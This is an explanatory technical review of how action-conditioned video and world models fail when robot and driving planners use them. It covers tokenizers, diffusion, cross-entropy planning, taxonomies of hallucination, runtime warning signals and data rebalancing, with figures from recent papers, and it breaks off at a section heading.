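# How generative video and scene prediction models fail when used for planning

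## How prediction models work and how planners use them

A generative video model is a neural network that takes a picture of a scene and an instruction and generates video frames that could plausibly come next. Robotics researchers and developers of self-driving cars use related models to choose actions. If a model can show what a table will look like after a robot arm pushes a cup, a computer can try many pushes in the model and have the robot carry out only the best one. A learned model that predicts how a scene will change, usually given an action, is called a world model. The procedure that uses its predictions to choose an action is called a planner.

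*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of predicting outcomes before acting to control theory and to the cognitive science of the 1960s, which proposed that minds do this by simulating events internally. Engineers have long used physics simulators, programs that compute motion from equations, for the same purpose. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these simulators need carefully prepared digital copies of the objects and struggle with cloth and other soft things. Learned models need recordings instead of digital copies.

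A learned model's errors are harder to foresee than those of a model built from written equations, because they come from its data and training. A planner choosing how a robot arm should push an object acts on the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. The real result of the chosen push is known only after the arm has moved, and the rejected pushes are never tested. A wrong prediction may lead to a spilled cup or have no effect, depending on which prediction was wrong and how the planner used it.

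### From one frame to a rollout

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with a now common design. It largely follows Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). The model makes a prediction as follows.

The model starts with a camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values. A tokenizer, made up of two networks called the encoder and the decoder, handles the compression. The encoder cuts the frame into 256 patches and reduces them to 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. These numbers are called the latent, and the model uses them to represent the frame. To train the tokenizer, Hansen and Wang hid up to 90 per cent of a frame's patches and adjusted the networks until they could fill in the missing patches.

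The dynamics model comes next and is the largest part, with 250 million of the model's 350 million adjustable parameters. It takes the latents of past frames and the proposed action, here a list of up to 16 numbers, and predicts the latent of the next frame. Hansen and Wang froze the tokenizer before training the dynamics model, so the dynamics model never handles pixels. If the encoder leaves a cup's handle out of the latent, the dynamics model predicts what will happen to a cup with no handle.

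Most current video models generate the next frame or latent from noise in several steps, using diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real examples, and the network learns to estimate that noise. Mei and colleagues give the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε is the true noise, x_t the noisy example, t the noise level and ε_θ the network's estimate. To make a prediction, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the past frames and the action to guide each step. In flow matching, the network learns the direction in which a noisy example must move to become a clean one, and the model makes a prediction by following that direction for a few steps. Hansen and Wang's model can generate each frame in four steps.

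Because the process starts from noise, the same frame and action can produce a different future each time. The loss doesn't account for the task, so an error in the tablecloth counts as much as an equal error in the cup.

The decoder then turns the predicted latent back into a frame that a person or an image-scoring program can inspect. The next step has no new camera frame, so the model uses its own prediction instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, write this as O_{t+1} ~ P(O_{t+1} | O_{1:t}, A_t). The model samples the next observation O given all observations so far and the action A, adds it to the history, and repeats. The result is a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. At 15 frames a second, the rate of Hansen and Wang's data, a horizon of 30 frames covers two seconds.

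World models also differ in how they represent the past. Some keep a compact state that they update at every step. This state can include information that no single frame shows, such as the speed of a rolling ball or the location of a spoon hidden behind a jug. Many video models have no such state and predict from a window of recent frames.

### What different models predict

A text-conditioned video generator takes a sentence, and often a first frame, and produces a clip. The clip can show how a task might unfold, but neither the generator's input nor its output contains motor commands. It is also hard to tell from a clip what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues point out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have learned something about falling, or the prompt may simply have mentioned a falling apple.

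An action-conditioned world model takes the proposed action as input, so its prediction should change when the action changes. Hou and colleagues consider this the most important kind for robots, and they do not count a network as a world model merely because it generates plausible video. The action can be represented in several ways. Hansen and Wang use plain numbers. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, first compute where the robot's joints will be and then draw the arm as a skeleton in each future frame, so the network only has to predict how everything else responds.

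Other models predict latents and never turn them back into pictures. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one used to plan a robot arm's actions. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result, the encoder turns it into a latent, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted latent is close to it. The model does not have to predict every change of light or texture, but an engineer who suspects a bad prediction has no video to look at.

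Driving systems often predict something more schematic. An occupancy model divides the space around the car into cells and predicts which will be occupied, and a motion forecaster predicts the paths of other vehicles and pedestrians. The planner then looks for a route that avoids the occupied cells and predicted paths. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorted 163 papers that present a world model and found 63 built on diffusion, 5 on V-JEPA-style latent prediction and only 4 on occupancy. The count excludes forecasters that predict only paths, so it understates how common schematic prediction is.

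### Choosing a push

Suppose a robot arm must push a mug to a mark 20 centimetres away on a table, with a camera overhead. Each candidate push is a sequence of five short gripper movements. The planner has an action-conditioned world model that can generate a video of any such push.

The planner begins by sampling 300 pushes roughly at random and generating a rollout for each. It then finds the mug in the last imagined frame and scores the push by the mug's distance from the mark. Most of the pushes miss the mug, leaving it 20 centimetres away. One catches the handle and spins the mug, which ends 14 centimetres away. Another hits the mug squarely and leaves it 5 centimetres short. The planner keeps the 30 best pushes and uses their average and spread to sample 300 new ones. After a few rounds the samples cluster together, and the best push leaves the imagined mug a centimetre from the mark.

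This search is the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimize the cost J = ‖p_H − g‖, where H is the horizon, p_H is the predicted final position of the mug and g is the mark. Each round draws candidates from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the lowest-cost candidates. The numbers 300, 30 and 5 are the settings in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), where the cost is a squared distance between latents. With these settings, one round takes 1,500 predicted steps, and a video model that needs four denoising steps per frame would run its network 6,000 times.

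The planner reduces each imagined video to a single score. An error in the mug's final position can change which push scores highest, while an error in the pattern on the mug does no harm if the final position is right. A search through hundreds of candidate pushes will tend to find ones that score well only because the prediction is wrong.

When the search ends, the arm carries out only the first of the five movements. The camera then takes a new frame, and the planner plans again from the mug's actual position. This is called model predictive control (MPC). If the mug slid 3 centimetres less than predicted, the next plan corrects for it. If the mug fell over, replanning comes too late. Planners differ in how much of a plan the robot executes before it takes a new frame. The V-JEPA 2 planner executes one action, whereas the planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned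 Robotic Planning* (2026) executes the whole optimized sequence. The more actions the robot executes between frames, the more it relies on the later steps of the rollout.

A planner can use a world model's predictions to rank candidate actions, as with the mug. It can also follow a generated video as a plan. A video model generates a video of the task succeeding, and an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action leads from one frame to the next, supplies the movements. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) calls this imagine-then-execute. Developers also train or test a policy, a network that maps observations directly to actions, inside the world model, so they need fewer trials on a real robot.

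### From Visual Foresight to 2026

*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) opens with the example of a robot pushing a cup of coffee across a table, and uses learned video prediction to plan pushes. Ten robot arms recorded 50,000 random pushes, with no human labels. The model trained on these recordings predicted images of 64 by 64 pixels, three steps or about 800 milliseconds ahead. The first plan took four rounds of CEM with 40 candidates each; after that, the robot replanned about every 200 milliseconds, with one round of 20. A user set the goal by clicking on a point on an object and on the place where it should go. On average, the point began 5.1 pixels from its goal and ended 2.5 pixels away, compared with 3.2 for the best of the simpler methods tested. The gain was modest, but the objects were not in the training data.

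Ebert, Finn and colleagues (*Visual Foresight*, 2018) made this into a general method for pushing and grasping objects and folding cloth. Rather than using a modern tokenizer, their model predicted how each pixel would move and warped the previous image accordingly. This let the planner follow the clicked point through the rollout. They explain that a planner that scores rollouts only by comparing the predicted image with a picture of the goal, pixel by pixel, puts the arm in the right place and neglects the object, because the arm fills much more of the image.

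Ebert and colleagues tested how much it helps to locate the object afresh in each camera image. On pushes of 15 centimetres, three versions of the system all succeeded 83 per cent of the time. On pushes of 30 centimetres, the version that relied on the model's own predictions to track the object succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, and the version that located it afresh in each image succeeded in 66 per cent. The test was small, with 20 long pushes and 15 short ones, but the gap is wide. They also describe the method's limits. The objects had to stay in view throughout, and the tasks were of medium length and usually involved one or two objects.

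Planners in 2026 still use the loop of predicting, scoring and acting, but with different components. In World Action Planner, a vision-language model (a network that takes in both pictures and text) proposes a movement, checks the imagined video for problems such as a collision with the rim of a basket, and corrects the proposal. It then ranks a small grid of neighbouring movements by their imagined outcomes. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to CEM, arguing that random sampling uses many compute-heavy rollouts on absurd or nearly identical candidates.

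Researchers are also developing planners that work only in latents. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a model that organizes its latents around objects reached 86.1 per cent success on robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1. Hou and colleagues see two further trends: networks that predict the future and generate the action together, and world models in which policies are trained. The Dreamer 4 agent is an example of the second trend, since it learns its behaviour inside its own world model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

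### Hallucination, support and regret

A hallucination is a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. The term comes from research on language models, where it usually means fluent but false text. Hansen and Wang apply it to any world model output that is visually plausible but detached from reality. Mei and colleagues use it mostly for violations of physics, such as objects that vanish or change shape. The broader definition suits planning better. Both definitions cover a video in which the gripper passes behind the mug and the mug slides to the mark anyway. But if the video shows the mug stopping on the mark when the real mug would stop 4 centimetres short, it misleads the planner without breaking any law of physics.

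Support is how well the training data covers the states and actions that the planner considers. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a ratio, α = π(a|x) / π_b(a|x). The numerator is the probability that the planner picks action a in scene x, and the denominator is the probability that whoever or whatever recorded the training data did so. Suppose half of the recorded pushes in scenes like the mug's were on the body of the mug, and 5 in 1,000 were on the handle. A planner that always pushes the body has a ratio of 2 there, while one that always pushes the handle has a ratio of 200 and relies entirely on an action the model has hardly any evidence about. If no recording shows a handle push, the ratio has no finite value, and more recordings of body pushes would not change that.

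Ebert and colleagues already took this kind of precaution in 2018. Their planner discarded any sampled action outside a permitted range so that the model would not receive inputs unlike its training data.

Regret is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best available one. For a planner that settles on a single action â, Kim and colleagues' definition reduces to E[μ(x, a*) − μ(x, â)], where μ is the real expected value of an action in scene x, a* is the best available action, and E averages over scenes. If the chosen push leaves the mug 6 centimetres from the mark and the best candidate would have left it 1 centimetre away, the regret is 5 centimetres. If no candidate would have done better than the chosen push, the regret is zero. Regret measures only how good the choice was among the available actions, so a planner with only poor candidates can have zero regret and still fail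 the task.

Low regret also doesn't require a good-looking video. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated arm whose red tip has to reach a target. One model generates a sharp video in which the tip reaches the target, but the action fails when the arm carries it out. Another generates a blurred video with a faint second copy of the arm, yet the planner uses it to pick the best available action.

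## Ways of classifying the faults

Researchers classify the faults of world models in different ways, and their choice determines which faults they can find. Of four schemes from May and June 2026, one sorts faults by the part of the model where they begin, another by what a viewer can see in the video, a third by a series of increasingly strict requirements, and the fourth by comparing two predicted futures.

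### Four principles

Hansen and Wang divide hallucinations by stage: the tokenizer gets the scene wrong, the dynamics model ignores the action, or a rollout of several steps produces impossible events. Because an early error passes into everything that follows, an engineer who doesn't know where it began may retrain the wrong network. Finding the stage usually requires access to the model's latents, which users of commercial video generators lack. The division also leaves out faults that arise because a planner searched through 300 predictions and picked a wrong one.

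A list of visible symptoms needs only the video and the instruction, so anyone can apply it to any generator. *RoboGaze* (2026) contains a detailed list of thirty types of fault. This kind of list misses videos that look flawless but show the wrong action. If the command was to push the mug 20 centimetres and the video shows a natural push of 12 centimetres, no frame contains a visible fault. In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also look for visible events, but they compare the generated video with a recording of what really happened, which would expose the short push. A planner can't make this comparison for most of the pushes it considers, because nobody has recorded them.

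*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third scheme, in which each requirement builds on the one before. It checks whether a video is physically coherent, then whether it matches the action, and then whether it shows failure when the action should fail. Coherence comes first because nobody can tell whether a model responds to an action if the objects in its video keep changing shape. The last check exposes optimism bias, a model's tendency to show success after an action that should fail. A viewer who didn't know that the action should fail would find nothing wrong with such a video. The scheme shows which requirement a model misses, but not which component is responsible. Its failure tests cover only the six kinds of bad action that the researchers chose.

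Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, instead gave video models pairs of prompts that differed in one physical detail, such as gentle or hard braking. In 314 cases, the videos passed every individual check, but in 8.3 per cent of those cases the two videos did not end in the difference that physics predicts. This fault can be found only by comparing the videos. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they describe failures without tracing them to a model's design or training data.

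### Thirty visible faults

*RoboGaze* presents a classification of failures and an automated evaluator that uses it, and tests both on 914 generated videos of robots handling objects. The videos came from five generators and last from 4.9 to 148.9 seconds. The paper defines a failure as any visible departure from a correct and physically plausible performance of the task, including images too poor for a viewer to judge. Annotators found 1,847 failures in 704 of the videos and none in the other 210.

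The classification has three groups, each with two dimensions, and five types in each dimension. The numbers show how often annotators recorded each type.

| Group | Dimension | Types and number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Task semantics | Task progress (412) | Task not completed 138; failed grasp 104; failed placement 87; premature end 52; unclear whether the task succeeded 31 |
| Task semantics | Instruction consistency (198) | Wrong object 61; wrong target location 54; wrong order of actions 33; wrong arm or gripper 28; ignored constraint 22 |
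| Entity consistency | Objects and scene (341) | Object disappears 98; object changes shape 79; object appears from nowhere 63; colour or texture drifts 60; object turns into another 41 |
| Entity consistency | Robot body (286) | Body deforms 81; invented part 74; missing part 58; duplicated arm or gripper 47; left and right confused 26 |
| Physics and observability | Physical plausibility (379) | Object passes through another 112; object jumps 86; object floats 71; object follows the gripper without visible support 58; other implausible motion 52 |
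| Physics and observability | Visual quality (231) | Blur 67; occlusion 49; corrupted frame 44; unstable camera 38; low visibility 33 |

Three types (unclear success, occlusion and low visibility) mean only that the frames don't show enough to judge what happened. They account for 113 failures, or 6.1 per cent. Every type also has a rule that distinguishes it from similar types. For example, the annotator records a failed grasp if the gripper closes and the mug stays on the table, but an object without visible support if the mug rises while the gripper isn't touching it.

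The developers collected criteria from twelve earlier benchmarks and taxonomies and kept those that a viewer could check in a single video. Two of them then described every failure in another 120 generated videos in their own words and grouped the descriptions. Over three rounds, they merged criteria that annotators could not tell apart, split those that covered two mechanisms, and wrote rules for the pairs that annotators had confused in a trial. They finalized the criteria before annotation of the 914 videos began. They point out that each dimension has five types because of this editing, not because of any pattern in how videos fail.

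In two checks, the list covered nearly all the failures that people noticed in generated robot videos. In the first, annotators could mark failures that fitted no type. They marked 73, but a senior review found that 52 belonged to an existing type, 9 were not failures, and 12 lay outside the classification. These annotators already knew the list, which may have shaped what they looked for. In the second check, annotators who had not seen the list described 96 failures in 40 videos, and another annotator matched all but four to at least one type. Odd lighting and shadows were the gap that appeared in both checks.

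Annotators agree less about a failure's type than about whether a video contains a failure at all. Three senior annotators labelled 180 of the videos independently, and the developers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.76 for whether a video contained a failure, 0.68 for the dimension and 0.58 for the exact type. When two annotators had marked the same event, they chose the same dimension 84 per cent of the time and the same type 60 per cent. Across all 914 videos, agreement on whether a failure was present was highest for instruction consistency, at 0.81, and much lower for physical plausibility, at 0.63. It also fell with length, from 0.77 for videos of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. Counts of objects that floated or jumped are therefore less certain than counts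 of tasks that went wrong.

The automated evaluator uses an existing vision-language model without further training. It derives a list of subtasks and objects from the instruction and the first frame, then examines the video in four-second windows. It has six specialized checks, one for each dimension, and runs up to three of them for each subtask. A final step, the critic, re-examines every reported failure and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another.

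The developers scored the reports with F1, which penalizes both missed and invented failures and reaches 100 for a perfect match. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, the evaluator scored 66.4. The same model scored 30.2 when only prompted to reason step by step, and 54.1 inside GLiDE, a detector of video-game glitches that the developers supplied with their own classification. Senior annotators scored 74.6 against one another on the 180 videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged whether two descriptions matched, so it was grading reports it had helped to write. The methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5.5 judged instead. Three people who didn't know which method had produced which report found a similar lead over GLiDE when both methods ran on a smaller model, Gemma4-31B.

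The evaluator's greatest advantage is that it raises few false alarms. It returned an empty report for 91 per cent of the faultless videos, compared with 19 per cent for step-by-step prompting. The critic accounts for most of this advantage. In a test with Gemma4-31B, removing the critic cut the share of correct empty reports from 86 to 21 per cent. Removing it also raised the share of severe failures found from 91 to 94 per cent, so the critic discards a few real failures. The evaluator scored 77.0 on instruction consistency, against 77.2 for people, and 54.8 on physical plausibility, against 70.1 for people. A developer who uses it to screen rollouts would get the least help with faults in contact and motion.

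It can still help to choose training videos. When the developers kept the better-ranked half of 240 newly generated videos, people judged 80 per cent of them usable as visual demonstrations, compared with 49 per cent for a random half. A video judged usable may still show a movement that a robot couldn't perform. The developers' classification doesn't cover safety, whether actions are feasible, or harm to a policy, and they warn that an empty report shows only that the sampled frames contain no visible failure. An empty report also doesn't confirm that the video matches the commanded movement, because the annotators saw the written instruction but not the motor commands.

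The severity ratings, which run from 1 for a cosmetic flaw to 5 for an impossible event, also depend on what a viewer can see, so they may not match the damage a flaw does to a plan. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) describes a planner that uses a world model to turn generated videos into workable actions. In two of the paper's examples, the generated video contains large artifacts, but the planner succeeds in one and fails in the other.

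### Six classes for planning

None of these schemes covers the whole path from the camera image to the chosen action. A more useful scheme for planning groups faults by where they start and separately records whether anyone could see them.

| Class | Origin | Visible sign | Example with the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene misread | The encoder turns the camera image into a wrong or incomplete latent | A decoded first frame that differs from the camera image; none if the model never decodes its latents | The latent contains no handle, so the rollout never shows the gripper catching on it |
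| Impossible motion | The dynamics model has learned a wrong account of contact or movement | Objects that merge, float, jump or change shape | The gripper sinks into the mug's wall and the mug slides along with it |
| Action not followed | The dynamics model makes too little use of the action | None in a single video; rollouts for different actions look too much alike | A gentle push and a hard push both leave the mug on the mark |
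| Drift and forgetting | The model builds on its own errors, or loses information about the past | Gradual changes, or an object that is different when it comes back into view | The arm passes in front of the mug, which reappears 5 centimetres to the left |
| Wrong spread of futures | The model gives possible outcomes the wrong probabilities or leaves some out | None in a single video; only many rollouts and real trials show it | The mug tips over in 3 of 10 real pushes but in none of 50 rollouts |
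| Errors found by search | The planner selects candidates whose predictions are wrong in their favour | Often none; the chosen rollout looks like a success | Of 300 pushes, the one with the best score would really miss the mark |

Four of the six faults can occur without any visible sign in a single video. A list of symptoms works best for impossible motion. Some generated plans in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* show an agent passing through a solid T-shaped block, jumping straight to its goal, or being in two places at once. A viewer can recognize each of these without knowing the intended action.

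Drift and forgetting may show only after a delay. The test videos in *MemoBench* (2026) follow an object undergoing a physical change. The camera turns away while the change continues, then turns back, and the model has to show the object in its new state. None of the ten models tested did this reliably. A video that ended before the camera turned back would not have shown the fault.

A longer video may not reveal that a model's samples leave out some possible futures. *StressDream* (2026) presents a method that steers a video model towards plausible failures while keeping the observations and actions the same, which exposes failures that ordinary sampling often misses. A planner that generates only one rollout per push could therefore choose a risky push because that rollout showed a possible success.

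A robot can also fail without any fault in its predictions. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts future scenes and controls a robot, and reviews 20 randomly chosen failures in each of two settings. In clean scenes, the model correctly predicted the bad outcome in 19 of the 20 failures, such as a block that the gripper never released, but chose the wrong action. In altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from how the model perceived the scene. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to show that the number of failed tasks is a poor guide to the quality of the predictions.

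### One vanished mug, several causes

Suppose the mug is in the camera image but missing from the last frame of a rollout. Under the rules of *RoboGaze*, an annotator records an occlusion if the arm could be hiding the mug and a disappearance only if nothing could be hiding it, but neither label identifies the cause.

The encoder may have left out the mug because the mug looked unlike anything in the training data. An engineer can check by decoding the first latent before any push. If the mug is missing, the encoder misread the scene, and a better dynamics model won't restore it. If the mug is there but disappears in plain view when the gripper touches it, the dynamics model is the more likely source of the fault.

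In other cases, the mug may vanish only after the arm has passed in front of it. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports tests of this kind on V-JEPA 2, whose predictor works in latent space. With the rest of the scene visible, the released predictor kept a hidden moving object in its predictions for one short block of frames. From 0.8 seconds on, its prediction was closest to a scene without the object in 60 to 97 per cent of decisions. Larger versions did no better, but retraining the predictor with a different method of masking parts of the video extended its memory to 1.1 seconds for moving objects and to the end of the test for stationary ones.

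A model that forgets hidden objects can still produce a last frame that looks normal. In one test in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), a screen moves in front of three objects and away again. The video generator Seedance 2.5 appeared to remove the objects and generate new ones when the screen moved away. A planner that scored only the last frame of such a video might detect a mug, for example, but the real mug could be in a different place.

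The model could also have predicted that the mug would go over the edge of the table. That prediction is correct if the push was hard enough. If the command was for a gentle push, the model hasn't followed the action. If gentle pushes occasionally send the mug over the edge but half of the rollouts show it, the model's distribution of outcomes is wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires rollouts for other pushes, repeated rollouts of the same push, and some real trials.

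Even if a model rarely makes objects disappear, the planner's search can make disappearances common among the rollouts it chooses. Suppose the task is to clear the mug from the mark, and a rollout scores well if the mark ends up empty. If the model deletes the mug in 2 of 300 candidate rollouts, those two score very well, and the next round of the cross-entropy method samples more pushes like them. An engineer who looked only at the chosen rollouts would overestimate how often the model deletes mugs, but might miss the fault entirely by looking only at random pushes.

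*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) deals with chains of errors by recording every visible error in a video and treating the earliest as the primary failure. Under this rule, a case in which the encoder loses a mug counts as a misread scene, whatever goes wrong later in the rollout. The timing of errors also matters when comparing models, because a model whose errors appear later may have got more of the preceding steps right than a model with the same number of errors. The video model CogVideoX often failed early because objects lost their shape before a chain of physical events could begin.

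## Misread scenes and gaps in the training data

A model can misread a scene before it predicts any motion. In an example from Hansen and Wang, a world model receives a picture of a maze that was not in its training data. The tokenizer puts the agent and the goal in the right places but draws the walls of a maze from that data, so every later frame of the rollout shows the wrong maze. This error is called perceptual hallucination, and it happens when the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one.

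Suppose a planner uses this model to find a route to the goal. The best route through the imagined maze may run straight into a wall of the real one. When the agent hits the wall, the planner takes a new frame and plans again. This is unlikely to help, because neither the network nor the maze has changed and the tokenizer is likely to produce the same wrong walls.

### Measuring the misreading

To study such errors, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded episodes, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks. The tasks include moving objects with a robot arm, walking, finding a way through mazes and playing Atari games. Each recording includes the true actions and rewards (numbers that measure success at the task), and researchers can try new actions in the simulators. Expert recordings alone contain too little variety, so the dataset also includes deliberately disturbed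 expert play, random actions, no action at all and human play. Hansen and Wang trained their 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other 10.

They test separately for each of their three modes of hallucination. They detect perceptual hallucination by comparing a frame with its reconstruction, before any prediction. They test whether the model ignores actions by giving each example in a batch the actions of another example, then dividing the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio below 1.1 means that the actions hardly affect the prediction. The third mode, scene divergence, covers implausible events in longer rollouts, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. A rollout counts as divergent if it matches the real video no better than a still picture of the last frame.

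Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the quality of a reconstruction in decibels. It equals 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the original picture and the reconstruction. Higher is better, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. On tasks from the training data, the tokenizer reached 38.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 1 per cent of the full range. On unseen tasks it reached 17.3 decibels, or about 14 per cent. PSNR treats all pixels alike, so it doesn't show whether a wall has moved or the whole picture is slightly too dark.

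When Hansen and Wang trained only the dynamics model on recordings of random actions from the new tasks, the reconstructions stayed at 17.2 decibels and the rollouts were 11.3 decibels worse than a still picture. Training the tokenizer on the same recordings as well raised the reconstructions to 35.8 decibels and made the rollouts 2.7 decibels better than a still picture.

### Warning signals at runtime

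Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that a planner can compute before it knows the real outcome. Computing them requires only the model, with no labels or extra training.

The tokenizer residual, u_r = ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖, measures how much a predicted latent ẑ changes when the decoder D turns it into a frame and the encoder E encodes that frame again. If the tokenizer can represent the predicted scene, the residual should be small.

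Flow instability, u_f, measures how much the model's estimates change as it turns noise into a prediction. At each step k of this process, the network estimates the finished latent, x̂₁⁽ᵏ⁾. u_f is the average change between consecutive estimates, ‖x̂₁⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x̂₁⁽ᵏ⁾‖, over the second half of the steps. The estimates settle quickly if the network has a clear basis for its prediction and keep changing if it doesn't.

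Inter-seed variance, u_s, measures how much a model's predictions differ across random starting noise, given the same past and action. For N predictions ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ with mean z̄, it can be written as (1/N) Σ ‖ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ − z̄‖².

All three signals rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical change in the latent from one frame to the next. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each divided signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, meaning that a higher signal goes with a worse rollout.

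They also measured how well the signals separate faulty cases from sound ones, using the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored between 0.87 and 0.89 for ignored actions and between 0.92 and 0.94 for divergent scenes. But the amount of motion, m, alone scored 0.93 for divergent scenes. When almost nothing moves, a still picture is already a good prediction, so a rollout counts as divergent more easily. Dividing by m also raises the signals in these quiet scenes. Some of the agreement between signals and errors may come from this shared dependence on motion. For ignored actions, motion alone scored only 0.80, so the signals outperformed it more clearly.

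Replacing a new maze with an old one seems to raise the residual, which averaged 3.86 on unseen tasks and 1.33 on seen ones. But if the tokenizer drew the old maze completely and perfectly, all three signals could, in principle, stay low, because the latent would change little in the round trip and rollouts from different noise could show the same wrong walls. Comparing the current camera frame with its own reconstruction is a more direct check, and the planner can do it before it predicts anything.

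Other detectors need extra training. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to check the predictions of DINO-WM, a world model that predicts in the latent space of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of pictures. The network learned from real transitions to estimate how far, and in which direction, a predicted latent would have to move to become a realistic next state. The estimated distance serves as the warning score. Its AUROC reached 0.80 in two navigation tasks, but this is not comparable with Hansen and Wang's scores because the labels differ. The network also helps locate errors. In long rollouts, the fifth of the image patches it rated most suspicious contained over 80 per cent of the error. However, the network checks whether the next state is reachable from the current latent, so if the encoder has misread the current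 frame, the check starts from the wrong scene.

A little evidence comes from real robots. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes a video model that estimates its own uncertainty for each part of the picture. In a test with 50 recorded movements of a robot arm in a toy kitchen, the estimated uncertainty rose where the arm approached an unfamiliar object, such as a skeleton in the background, and when the lighting was new.

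A signal that tracks prediction error may still be a poor guide to whether a plan will work. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested planning on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They planned 256 episodes in each of four settings, from familiar expert recordings to scenes with changed colours, shapes and sizes. The prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in the most unfamiliar setting. These tests also don't show whether a warning signal remains reliable once a planner searches for actions that keep it low.

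### Rebalancing the data and adding to it

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination occurs mainly where training data is scarce. MMBench2 has 260 training episodes per task, but an episode can last 25 frames or 1,000. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26 per cent of all frames, and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7 per cent. Sampling frames at random therefore gives a model little training on the short tasks. Hansen and Wang trained each of the two networks for another 30,000 steps, this time choosing tasks with equal probability. Across the 200 training tasks, reconstructions improved by 0.44 decibels and rollouts by 0.88 decibels, the action test's ratio rose by 0.29, and all three warning signals fell.

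Extra training time doesn't explain these gains. In one comparison, the tokenizer and the dynamics model both received the extra steps, but only the tokenizer had balanced data, and rollouts improved by 0.42 decibels. Balancing the dynamics model's data too raised the gain to 0.88 decibels. A tokenizer trained for 30,000 more steps with the old sampling reconstructed no better than before.

Balancing can't supply scenes that the dataset lacks, and reconstruction on the unseen tasks stayed at about 17 decibels. Hansen and Wang therefore used several methods to collect 50 new episodes for each of the 10 unseen tasks and 10 familiar ones, and trained both networks further on each collection. One method, which they call curiosity, tries action sequences in the world model and carries out the one with the highest tokenizer residual, so that the new recordings cover what the model predicts badly.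 They then had a planner choose actions with the cross-entropy method. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| New recordings for the unseen tasks | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout compared with a still picture (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after balanced training) | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No action | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
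| Curiosity | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Curiosity-driven data scored within about 10 per cent of the expert and human recordings and required neither an expert nor a person. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the gap between 0.325 and 0.362 is weak evidence. The combined collection also contains more episodes than any single collection.

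The recordings with no action or random actions made the pictures far more accurate and the planning worse. Recordings without actions can teach a tokenizer what a maze looks like, but they contain no evidence about what the agent's actions do. Recordings of random actions do contain such evidence, but they may rarely reach the states that matter for the task. Planning may also have suffered because the planner starts its search from actions proposed by a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. If that policy also learned from the new recordings, random or absent actions would have given the search a bad starting point, and expert recordings a good one. The scores don't distinguish this effect from differences in the quality of the world model.

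Reconstruction quality also predicts planning performance poorly across different tasks. After balanced training, the model scored 0.256 on the 10 familiar tasks, where its reconstructions reached 38 decibels, and 0.276 on the unseen tasks, where they reached 17 decibels. The planner could therefore get some use out of badly misread scenes, perhaps because the tokenizer still placed the agent and the goal correctly, or because the imitation policy had already proposed reasonable actions. But the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that misreading is harmless.

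### Is missing data the whole explanation?

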